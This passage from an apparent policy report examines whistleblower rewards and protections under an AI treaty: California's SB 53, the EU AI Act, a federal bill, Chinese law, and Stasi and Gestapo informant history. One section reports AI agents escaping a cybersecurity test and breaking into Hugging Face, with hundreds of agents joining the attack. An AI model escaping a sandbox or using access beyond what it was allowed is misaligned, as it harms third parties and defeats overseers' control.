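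The bill has had wide support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 1 for the House version in April 2026, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The Senate passed its version unanimously in May, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The full House had apparently not voted on it by early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported then that congressional leaders had agreed to put three other chip bills into the annual defence legislation, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. One of those bills would require exported chips to carry a tracking mechanism, so Congress was closer to adopting technical monitoring than rewards. A separate bill to protect the jobs of AI employees who report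 dangers was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### When the violator is a state

Suppose an engineer discovers that her government is secretly training a forbidden model. Under the SEC's formula, she would receive up to 30% of the money the authority collected. The authority would probably collect nothing, because arms control treaties do not normally fine their members, and even economic sanctions would not produce money to share.

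Paying the whistleblower would be difficult even if the authority had the money. The police could notice a foreign bank transfer, or ask how someone on her salary had bought a flat. They could also threaten her parents. She might have to leave the country before she could safely spend anything, and her government could refuse to let her go, as Israel did with Mordechai Vanunu.

The payment could also hurt her in court. A prosecutor could easily persuade a judge, or the public, that an engineer with $10 million in a foreign account had sold her country's secrets. If she fled, the reward could weaken her claim to asylum, because her government would say that she had acted for money rather than political conviction.

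Rewards could also make a whistleblower less credible abroad, because a large cash prize would tempt people to invent violations, as the hope of asylum apparently tempted Curveball. Honest colleagues might stay away if the scheme looked like a rival's intelligence operation. The government could also outbid any reward by raising salaries on the secret project and paying anyone who exposed a whistleblower, much as China pays for reports about spies.

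The evidence since 1971 mostly supports Portnoy's doubts about rewards. Beri and Baker's sample includes government whistleblowers, some from intelligence agencies, and nearly everyone in it had moral motives. But this doesn't show that money would be useless to an engineer who already wants to report and needs to support a family in exile.

### Paying without a fine

The simplest remedy is a fund that treaty members pay into in advance. The authority could publish fixed rewards based on the seriousness of the violation instead of the size of a fine. In the earlier illustration, a treaty with 193 members received about one true tip a year. Paying $10 million for each true tip would cost members an average of about $52,000 a year, which is trivial compared with national defence spending. Screening the false tips would probably cost far more than the rewards.

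Governments already offer rewards of this kind. The US State Department's Rewards for Justice programme has offered up to $10 million for information about people who carry out cyberattacks on American infrastructure for a foreign government. It pays from public funds, so it doesn't need to collect a fine. In 2021 it opened a reporting channel on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, and said that it might pay in cryptocurrency or help people relocate. These measures solve part of the delivery problem but don't address the accusation of treason, since one government is openly paying for information about another.

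An international fund would look somewhat better if every member contributed and the same rewards applied to violations by any of them. An American engineer could then claim as much for exposing a secret American project as a Chinese engineer could for exposing a Chinese one. Each member would also have to change its law to make accepting the money legal. A member that had signed a clause providing for rewards, like Clark and Sohn's, could still call an engineer who reported it a traitor, but she could argue in her defence that it had agreed to the rewards.

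Governments that violate the treaty often depend on companies, and companies can be fined. A secret state project needs chips, and it may buy them through a distributor with offices and bank accounts in countries that enforce the treaty. The person who reported the distributor could receive a share of its fine, even if the state paid nothing. These rewards would help expose the suppliers of a large project, but probably not a small team that used chips its government already owned.

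On rare occasions the international community has made a state pay. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council diverted part of Iraq's oil revenue into a fund for the victims, which eventually paid out about $52 billion. The Council could do this because Iraq had lost a war and needed permission to sell its oil. A nuclear-armed state with a lead in AI would be in a much stronger position to refuse.

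The authority would also have to decide what counts as proof. If it paid only after inspectors had confirmed a violation, a government could deny the whistleblower her reward by keeping the inspectors out. If it paid for any plausible story, it would attract fabricators like Curveball. It could reasonably pay a modest sum for information that independent assessors had checked against other evidence, and the rest if an inspection or later disclosures confirmed it. Reports like Kamel's, that a country no longer has a weapon, would rarely earn the second payment.

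The authority could compensate whistleblowers for their losses instead of offering a prize, which would be less conspicuous. It could cover lost salary, legal fees, housing and the cost of moving a family, and hold the money abroad until the whistleblower could collect it. A few years' salary would have helped Mirzayanov's family a great deal, and a prosecutor would have found it harder to present as payment for betrayal than a prize. Compensation would also let the authority support people who reported honestly but whose claims it could not confirm. The authority would have to limit how long it supported each person, or someone who invented a report could live on the fund for years.

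## Employees of AI companies and the laws that protect them

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and was prepared to lose nearly $2 million as a result. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign the agreement, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Vox reported in May 2024 that people who signed could not tell anyone the agreement existed. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage, and that the law gave Kokotajlo little protection.

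The agreements had the opposite effect to a reward scheme, because staff stood to lose money if they spoke. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that year about the company's alleged use of illegally restrictive nondisclosure agreements, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law did little to help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement agreements that covered such risks and to tolerate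 open criticism. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and a promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other ways of raising their concerns had failed.

### Dangers that no law forbids

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. That works reasonably well for fraud, which is illegal everywhere. But suppose a researcher finds that an AI model gives unusually good advice on growing a dangerous virus, and her managers plan to release the model anyway. If no law forbids the release, she has no violation to report, and the company may be free to fire her for telling the government.

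American federal law has long protected reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, but only by government employees. Sayidali and colleagues write that private employees are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts. New York is an exception. Its general whistleblower law covers reports of significant harm to even a single person, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

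A legislature can protect employees who report danger, or it can give companies duties and protect employees who report breaches. Breaches are often easier for an employee to recognize. She may not know whether a model will ever kill anyone, but she will know if the company has published a false account of its safety tests. A treaty that capped the size of training runs would help in the same way if each country wrote the cap into its own law, because an engineer can read the number of operations from a training log.

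### Three sets of rules

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to companies that have trained, or started training, an AI model with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's general Whistleblower Directive, from 2019, now covers reports about breaches of the EU's AI Act. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would be the first federal protection written specifically for AI workers.

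| | California SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees; for dangers that break no law, only those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and some relatives | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Violations of law; specific and substantial dangers from a "catastrophic risk" | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law involving AI; failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let others take advanced AI |
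| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, colleagues with power to investigate | The employer, national authorities, the EU's AI Office; the public in some circumstances | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, colleagues with power to act |
| Remedy | Damages, court orders and legal fees; fines of up to $10,000 | Set by national law; the employer has to justify how it treated the person | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
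| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force for AI Act reports since August 2026 | Pending |

### California's narrow definition of danger

SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this excludes cyberattacks of any size that a person directs the model to carry out.

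Suppose a researcher thinks a model has a one in a thousand chance of helping somebody kill 10,000 people with a virus. To be protected, she needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. But a court would have to decide whether one in a thousand is a material risk, and she could lose her job if it decided that it wasn't.

Whether SB 53 protects an employee can depend on their job. Any employee may report a violation of the law, such as a misleading safety statement. But for dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects only people responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by a model that has escaped control. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, although a court could limit it to a few members of a safety team. An engineer who learns about a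 danger outside their own work might not be protected.

California's AI safety law does not protect contractors, even though AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published by San Francisco Public Press, reports that the bill's sponsor later said he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

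SB 53's ban on silencing contracts is probably its most useful clause. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), developers may not adopt or enforce any policy or contract that prevents employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations. An agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general. But SB 53 does not protect people who go to the press, so it would have met only part of Kokotajlo's complaint, because he wanted to warn the public.

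The law also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and inform their directors every quarter. This would make it harder for managers to suppress a warning, but it doesn't help much if the directors approve of what the managers are doing.

The maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit is a more serious threat because, under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the employer has to prove that it had other grounds for its actions, and an employee who wins can recover her legal fees.

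A report may not stop a company from releasing a model, even if the researcher who filed it keeps her job. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and the Institute for Law & AI adds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

### Reporting to Brussels

The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language and submit evidence in any relevant format, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). Within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances, they should hear what the office has done, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

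For the first eight months, the tool's users could not automatically rely on the directive's protection against retaliation, and confidentiality was their main safeguard. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, argued that existing product safety rules might already cover some concerns, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. The directive began to cover AI Act reports on 2 August 2026, the same day the office "started enforcing" the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

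The directive does not generally cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but lawful. This gap matters less than it would in the United States, because the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignored a serious danger might therefore be breaking the law. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, which is close to what the Right to Warn signatories wanted.

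Its main weakness is its limited geographical reach, since American and Chinese companies do most of the work on the largest models. An engineer in San Francisco can send evidence to Brussels, but she probably can't use European employment law if her employer fires her. Koch compares this to the situation in the United States, where regulators accept tips from overseas but have limited power to protect the people who send them.

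### The federal bill

The federal bill would cover contractors, former employees and a wider range of dangers than SB 53, with no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. Workers could not sign away their rights, and companies could not force them into private arbitration first. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days.

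However, the clause on dangers protects reports of "any failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, which is slightly narrower than protecting reports of the danger itself. If an engineer went to Congress on the day she discovered a problem, her employer could argue that it had not yet had time to respond. She would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, but courts might struggle to decide what response is appropriate when nobody knows how to fix the problem.

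Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues report that he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and the bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500.

The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before a new Congress begins in January. Somebody would probably reintroduce it, because three of its six original Senate sponsors are Democrats and Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

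### Illinois and New York

Illinois borrowed most of California's approach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and much the same definition of a covered employee. Like California's SB 53, it requires an anonymous internal channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents this as an improvement on California. Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to prohibit retaliation for good-faith reports of violations of the Act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. This amendment should help employees outside the safety team.

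New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. But the state's general whistleblower law covers reports of dangers as well as illegal acts, so an AI engineer in New York may have better protection than one in California.

Ordinary citizens can also file reports. Illinois must set up a way for anyone to report a critical safety incident, although officials only "may" review these reports, while they must review those from companies. The EU's AI Office has a separate complaint tool that any person or organisation can use to report a suspected breach, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. These channels seem best suited to harms that people can see, since someone outside a company would rarely know about a training run.

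### What has come out so far

Outsiders can't easily tell how much employees have used these laws, because internal reports stay inside the company and the AI Office keeps its sources confidential.

One dispute that became public shows how hard it is to judge retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that coworkers will notice. SB 53 would shift some of the burden of proof to the employer, but its danger clause would apply only if her concerns involved a risk on the scale of 50 deaths.

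Beri and Baker found that half of the whistleblowers in their sample first reported to somebody outside the organisation, and that over 80% had done so by their last report. At least 67% made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. A year is fairly quick for accounting fraud, but an AI company can train and release several models in that time, so a treaty authority would want reports much sooner.

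In the best-known AI incident of summer 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face itself, rather than a whistleblower, made the attack public on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In August, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

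The victim spoke first, then the company, then the investigators. An OpenAI employee could hardly have reported the attack before the company traced it. But an employee might have known beforehand that the test environment was weak, and Sayidali and colleagues use this possibility to show that current law might not protect someone who gave a warning. The federal bill's clause on security lapses might not help either, because it covers lapses that let other people take an AI system, not lapses that let the system escape. The employee would have to rely on the bill's clause about dangers. Under SB 53, the employee would need reasonable cause to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

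Hugging Face had strong reasons to look for intruders and was free to talk about them. A secret training run would usually have no such victim, so its discovery would depend much more on insiders.

### Advice before reporting

An employee with a vague worry can talk to several independent services before deciding whether to report it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative lets people put anonymous questions to outside experts without revealing confidential information. The Signals Network helps whistleblowers find lawyers, psychological support and, if necessary, a safe place to stay. Psst.org lets people deposit information in encrypted form, and looks for deposits from others about the same problem so that nobody has to come forward alone. The Signals Network and Psst.org both support the federal bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office.

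Expert advice helps people recognise a violation when they see one, which is Portnoy's third condition. It could also help an employee show later that she had reasonable cause for her belief. Beri and Baker want an official AI whistleblower office to offer similar advice, including to people in psychological distress. Someone who has not yet decided to involve the government may find it easier to trust an independent service, but such a service can't order an investigation.

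Matching people works best when many of them know about the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has an independent 20% chance of making a deposit. The chance that at least two people do so is about 62% if ten people know (1 − 0.8^10 − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8^9) and about 10% if three know.

### Employees in China

China has no obvious equivalent of SB 53, but its employees do have some rights. The constitution gives citizens a right to complain about officials and forbids retaliation against those who do. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to create systems for internal whistleblowers, and to reward and protect people who report serious violations or major hidden risks. On paper, this goes further than most American law because it covers risks as well as violations. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also let users report services that break them.

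Employees may not be able to rely fully on these promises. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, for warning colleagues in a private chat about an illness that resembled SARS. His warning embarrassed local officials but did not accuse the state of anything. He died of Covid-19 the next month, and the authorities withdrew the reprimand only after a public outcry.

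The Chinese government might well welcome a tip about a private company that was breaking a treaty China wanted to keep. But an engineer who reported on a secret state project would risk severe punishment. Supplying state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation can bring life imprisonment, and a 2023 revision extended the counter-espionage law to other documents and data that bear on national security. A letter to an international AI inspectorate could easily fall under these laws unless the treaty required China to change them.

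Beri and Baker suggest that the United States give foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which are for witnesses and informants who help American law enforcement. Such a visa could let a Chinese engineer live in the United States, but she would first have to get out of China.

### When the government is the violator

Whistleblower laws for AI employees are mostly written for cases where a company has done something wrong and the government wants to know about it. They are poorly suited to cases where the government itself is secretly training a model that a treaty forbids. Illinois defines a frontier developer as a nongovernmental person or organisation. Illinois and California both exclude "lawful activity" of the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A project that breaks a treaty could still be lawful at home if the government had never written the treaty's limits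 into domestic law.

The size thresholds are also too high. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is 100 times the limit in the model treaty by Scher and colleagues. A company that used 10^25 operations would exceed the treaty's limit tenfold without becoming a frontier developer in California. The six researchers in their rented office would need about 200 years to reach California's threshold with their sixteen chips. They also work for themselves, so they have no employer for the law to restrain.

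The federal bill would protect an engineer on a secret American project who wrote to a member of Congress, and her letter would be valuable if Congress did not know about the project. But the bill covers only a "lawful act", so she would probably lose its protection if she sent classified details to someone without clearance. None of the American laws clearly protects a letter to an international authority. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants but not intelligence agency staff, who have separate and generally weaker rules.

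The remedies don't match the danger either. A court can order a company to rehire an engineer and pay her double the wages she lost, but that would do little for someone in Vanunu's position.

EU law comes closest to what a treaty would need. An engineer in France can report a French company to an office in Brussels, and French law must protect her if she does. This is a small version of the clause Rotblat wanted. But EU governments kept military and national security uses out of the AI Act and classified information out of the whistleblower directive. If the same engineer moved to a secret military project, she could lose both the right to report it to Brussels and her legal protection if she reported it anyway.

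## When citizens are asked to report on one another

An engineer who reports her company to Brussels is accusing people more powerful than she is, as Vanunu and Mirzayanov did when they exposed secret state programmes. Such reports make powerful organisations easier to hold to account. When someone instead tells the authorities about a colleague, neighbour or relative, a powerful body gains more information about people who have little power of their own.

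It isn't always obvious whether a report is aimed at someone more powerful or less powerful. If the six researchers in the rented office hired an assistant and she reported them to the police, she would be accusing her employers, but the state would be learning about six private citizens. So it probably matters more how much power the accused have relative to whoever receives the report than relative to the person who sends it.

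### A ban that reaches into private homes

The 1958 proposal was about missiles, so citizens would mostly have reported on people in power rather than on one another. Building a missile force takes so many people that almost anyone who reported one would be accusing a government or its contractors.

A ban on AI research would cover work that one person can do alone. Much of it needs only a few chips, which a graduate student can rent online by the hour. The people who could notice would be her flatmate, her supervisor and the strangers she asks for help on a programming forum.

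They would also find it hard to tell whether she was breaking the rules. A student who gets a small model to train faster for a class project may have found the kind of improvement the treaty forbids, whereas nobody builds an intercontinental missile by accident.

A treaty could exempt hobbyists or any experiment below a certain size. But instruments are worst at detecting small experiments, so officials worried about those experiments would be tempted to ask the public to report them.

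### East Germany's informants

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 189,000 unofficial informants by 1989, roughly one for every 90 citizens, according to the German federal archives' *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*. The encyclopedia entry *Unofficial collaborator* notes that the historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk questioned this total in 2013. The figure may count some people twice because they used more than one cover name, and the files include others who never reported anything. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives an estimate of 620,000 informants over East Germany's entire existence.

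Stasi officers chose whom to approach and generally turned away volunteers. A recruit agreed to work in secret, kept an ordinary job, and regularly met an officer to report on friends, colleagues and neighbours. Political conviction was the most common motive, according to DW. The Bundesarchiv also mentions a sense of duty, hopes of advancement and fear of reprisals, and says that young recruits often longed for recognition.

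People reported by the informants could lose a promotion or a university place without being charged. Their relatives often got into trouble too. The Stasi also spread stories with just enough truth to ruin a person's reputation.

In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) tried to measure how the Stasi's informant network affected East Germans after the state collapsed. They could not simply compare places with many and few informants, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people already distrusted the government. Instead, they compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The central government made policy for the whole country, but each Stasi district office decided how to watch its own territory, so these counties could be alike in most ways and still have different numbers of informants.

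For each county, they calculated the average share of residents who were active informants between 1980 and 1988. It ranged from 0.12% to 1.03%, with a mean of 0.38%. They then used a household survey that began interviewing East Germans in June 1990, and matched each person to the county where he or she had lived before the Berlin Wall fell. In simplified form, they estimated

Y = α + β × S + P + C + ε.

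Y is an outcome for one person, such as trust in strangers, and S is the density of informants in that person's old county. P captures whatever a pair of neighbouring counties has in common, and C stands for other characteristics of the person and the county. They wanted to estimate β, the effect of informant density. Because county-specific factors might have affected the number of informants, they predicted each county's density from the average in the rest of its district and used only the predicted part.

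The results below are for an increase of one standard deviation in informant density, which is about 14 extra informants per 10,000 residents.

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Probability of intending to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Monthly income | €84 lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
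| Probability of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

Interest in politics was already lower just after reunification in 1990, and the effects on income and unemployment became clear by the mid-1990s. The results hardly changed when Lichter and colleagues took political arrests into account, which suggests the informants did damage even where the police arrested few people.

The finding about trust depends heavily on the method. In the raw data, people from counties with more informants trusted strangers slightly more. They trusted strangers less only when neighbouring counties were compared across district borders, and the study had only 14 districts to compare. But neighbouring counties with different informant densities had not differed noticeably in turnout, unemployment or religion before the war, so the method seems to compare similar places.

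The effect on trust is fairly small, but every county in the study had informants, so the study measured only the harm from adding more. The harm from having any informants at all could be much larger.

An AI treaty would not need informants throughout society. If 20,000 researchers matter to frontier development, a number within Scher's range, about 220 informants could watch them as densely as the Stasi watched East Germany.

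### Settling scores through the Gestapo

Unlike the Stasi's network, a public tip line takes reports from anyone. The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, is a closer comparison. Gellately's *Denunciations and Nazi Germany* (1997) describes how historians came to see ordinary citizens who volunteered information as important to the everyday terror.

In *Politische Penetration und gesellschaftliche Reaktion*, Mann (1979) examined a sample of 825 Gestapo cases from Düsseldorf between 1933 and 1944. Reports from the public started 213 of them, or 26%, more than any other source. Mann thought the real share was at least a third, because local Nazi organisations also passed on what people told them.

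He could identify a motive in 130 of the 213 cases. The accuser was trying to settle a private conflict in 80 of these and acting out of loyalty to the regime in only 50. The private conflicts included 28 disputes between people in the same building, 15 family rows, 6 cases of business competition and 5 quarrels at work.

In one of Mann's cases, from 1941, the director of a metals institute accused one of his engineers of treason for copying secret documents. The Gestapo found that the engineer had made a promising invention and that the two men were fighting over the patent. It filled two volumes of more than 100 pages each before dropping the case, and took the unusual step of clearing the engineer's name in writing. As far as Mann could tell, nothing happened to the director.

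These figures come from one city, and Mann could not establish a motive in 39% of the reports. *Denunziation im Dritten Reich* (2001) argues that it is too simple to call Nazi Germany a "self-policing society". Many cases were trivial and ended in a warning, and the number of reports is a poor guide to how many people supported the regime. The article also points out that only people in someone's private surroundings can detect what he does there. For AI research at home, those people are flatmates and spouses, who are also the most likely to have a personal quarrel with the researcher.

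### Rewards in China, a ban in the United States

In November 2015, China opened a national hotline for reports of suspected spying, and in April 2017 the authorities began offering rewards of up to 500,000 yuan, then about $73,000, according to Global Voices' *China's Latest Step to Root Out Foreign Spies* (2017).

In June 2022 China's Ministry of State Security issued new rules with four levels of payment, from less than 10,000 yuan to more than 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). People can also receive certificates, which the rules call "spiritual rewards", as Gan reports in *China offers $15,000 cash — or a ‘spiritual reward’ — for national security tip-offs*. The rules were meant to standardise the rewards and motivate the public as threats from foreign intelligence agencies grew, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China offers public hefty cash reward for spy tip-offs* (2022).

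The scheme pays only for verified information or specific clues (Sixth Tone, *China Offers Rewards Over $15,000 for National Security Tipoffs*, 2022). But it covers any breach of national security, and the ministry that wants the reports also judges them. A colleague might earn more than a month's salary by reporting an engineer who wrote to an international AI inspectorate.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration in the United States planned a national reporting programme called Operation TIPS, the Terrorism Information and Prevention System. It would have asked truck drivers, train conductors, letter carriers and utility workers to report suspicious activity. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, the pilot would have recruited a million people in ten cities, starting in August 2002.

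The president of the Teamsters union supported the plan and offered 500,000 truck drivers as recruits (Democracy Now!'s *US Postal Workers Say No to Operation Tips*). But many of the other recruits would have had routine access to people's homes. The ACLU argued that they would in effect be searching homes without warrants, and that the programme would waste resources on useless tips and encourage vigilantism and racial profiling (Fox News' *Postal Service Opposes Citizen Spy Program*). In July the Postal Service declined to take part (Lawrence Journal-World's *Postal Service won’t join TIPS program*).

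Members of both parties opposed Operation TIPS. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House of Representatives, insisted that the bill creating the Department of Homeland Security leave the programme out (ACLU's *Republican Majority Leader Armey Rejects White House Plans for Operation TIPS* (2002)). The Democratic senator Patrick Leahy tried to remove it from the Senate version. As a compromise, the Justice Department offered to withhold the hotline number from workers whose jobs brought them into contact with private homes, but still recruit in transport and shipping (ACLU).

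Congress banned the whole programme that November, before it had started. The ban was still in force in May 2025, according to a copy of the U.S. Code's *Prohibition of the Terrorism Information and Prevention System* (2002), but it names only Operation TIPS. In 2010 the Department of Homeland Security launched "If You See Something, Say Something", a national campaign that asks the public to report suspicious behaviour to the police.

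### The civil-liberties objection

The strongest civil-liberties argument against having citizens report on one another is that even a decent government that sincerely wanted to prevent superintelligence could do great harm by asking people to report AI research.

Most of the people the authority investigated would be innocent, just as most tips about states would be false if few states cheated. Suppose a country has a million people who could run AI experiments at home, and 50 of them are doing forbidden research. Citizens report one in five of those 50 and one in a thousand of everyone else. The authority then receives 10 true reports and about 1,000 false ones, so around 99% of the accused have done nothing wrong.

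A false accusation would harm the accused even if it never led to a trial. Investigators can't check a claim about secret research without reading the person's code, notes and messages, and they might take her computers for months. A competitor could report her just to delay her work, much as the institute director tried to use the Gestapo against his engineer. In Mann's sample, the Gestapo arrested about a quarter of the people reported for private reasons and held them for three days on average.

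Suspicion would also fall unevenly. *"Polenfreundlichkeit" and Pettiness* (Weyland, 2024) describes how people in the Ruhr during the Second World War denounced residents with Polish roots for supposed loyalty to Poland. If rival powers signed an AI treaty, researchers with family in the other country would be obvious targets.

People would also decide not to do some research, and this harm would be invisible. A student who doesn't know exactly what the law prohibits will avoid anything close to it. She may avoid permitted work on making models safer, because it uses many of the same experiments as prohibited work, and stop discussing half-formed ideas with colleagues who might misunderstand them. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that constant surveillance undermines people's sense of autonomy and competence, which weakens their motivation to do creative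 work.

A little evidence for this comes from East Germany. In *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), an early version of their study, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch reported fewer patents per person in counties with more informants. Their summary of the 2019 version no longer mentions patents, so this result deserves less confidence than the ones on trust and income.

Finally, the powers could outlast the danger that justified them. Countries can relax a ban on missiles if relations between them improve, but a dangerous algorithm stays dangerous for as long as people have computers, so nobody could easily say when an AI research ban was no longer needed. The reporting office would have staff, files and a public used to calling it. A later government could add encryption tools or leaked documents to the list of things to report. It could also use the research ban against independent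 experts, who are most likely to recognise a secret AI project run by the government itself.

Asking citizens to report on one another could even make them less willing to report on their government. Lichter and colleagues found that people from counties with more informants took less interest in politics and were less likely to vote. Citizens who have learned to avoid attention seem unlikely to write to an international authority about their own government.

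### Which safeguards have a record

Supporters of citizen reporting can accept most of this and reply that it describes badly designed systems. They would limit reports to a few serious violations, require evidence, punish malicious accusers, leave people free to stay silent, and send the reports to an independent body.

The SEC's scheme shows how reporting works when its scope is narrow, since it covers securities law. But its targets are mostly companies rather than individuals working at home, so it reveals little about how a scheme that covered hobbyists would work. The Justice Department's narrower version of Operation TIPS might have been informative, but Congress banned it before it began.

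An AI treaty could accept reports only about organisations, or only about experiments above a certain size. Under the first rule, people could report the six researchers if they had registered a company, but perhaps not if they worked as a group of friends. This gap is probably worth accepting, because closing it would expose every hobbyist to reports from their neighbours.

Evidence requirements have been used much more. The European Commission of Human Rights, which Portnoy took as a model, screened out nearly all the complaints it received. But a determined accuser can manufacture evidence. In 1935 a man told the Düsseldorf Gestapo that a building worker was hiding a communist leaflet, and officers found it in the worker's sofa. The informer, who was having an affair with the worker's wife, had written the leaflet and planted it himself. Copying forbidden code onto a flatmate's laptop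 would be even easier, so investigators would need signs of sustained work, such as months of experiment logs or bills for rented chips, before treating a file as proof.

Nazi Germany tried to deter malicious reports with severe penalties. In 1934 the interior minister ordered officials to stamp out denunciation, and in September 1939 the security chief Reinhard Heydrich threatened malicious accusers with concentration camps. Yet around then Heydrich was also calling for a national reporting service. Reports to the Düsseldorf Gestapo rose to a peak in 1941. In February of that year, Heydrich's subordinate Heinrich Müller told local offices to check the motives of people who reported their spouses, because some wanted grounds for divorce.

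At least some of the threats were carried out. The man who planted the leaflet went to prison for two and a half years, and a University of Oregon page on the subject mentions 706 Cologne cases of alleged false denunciation. Reports fell sharply from 1942, but Düsseldorf was also losing much of its population, so the penalties may have contributed little to the decline.

Honest courts would probably punish false accusers more consistently than the Nazis did. They would still need proof that the accuser knew the report was false, which is difficult to get when forbidden and permitted research look so similar. Harsher penalties would also discourage honest people from reporting when they weren't sure what they had seen.

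If reporting were voluntary, and not the legal duty that Bohn and Rotblat proposed, a husband who did not want to inform on his wife could at least stay silent. But the East German record shows that this safeguard can do little alone. Lichter and colleagues say that the Stasi very rarely forced people to become informants, yet it recruited well over 100,000.

Sending reports to an independent body is probably the most important safeguard, but it has the fewest relevant precedents. The Gestapo, the Stasi and China's Ministry of State Security all answered to the governments that decided what counted as disloyalty. The European Commission of Human Rights was independent, but it heard individuals' complaints against governments rather than reports about other citizens. An international AI authority that received a report about a student would need the local police to help search her flat, so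 her government would still learn of the accusation.

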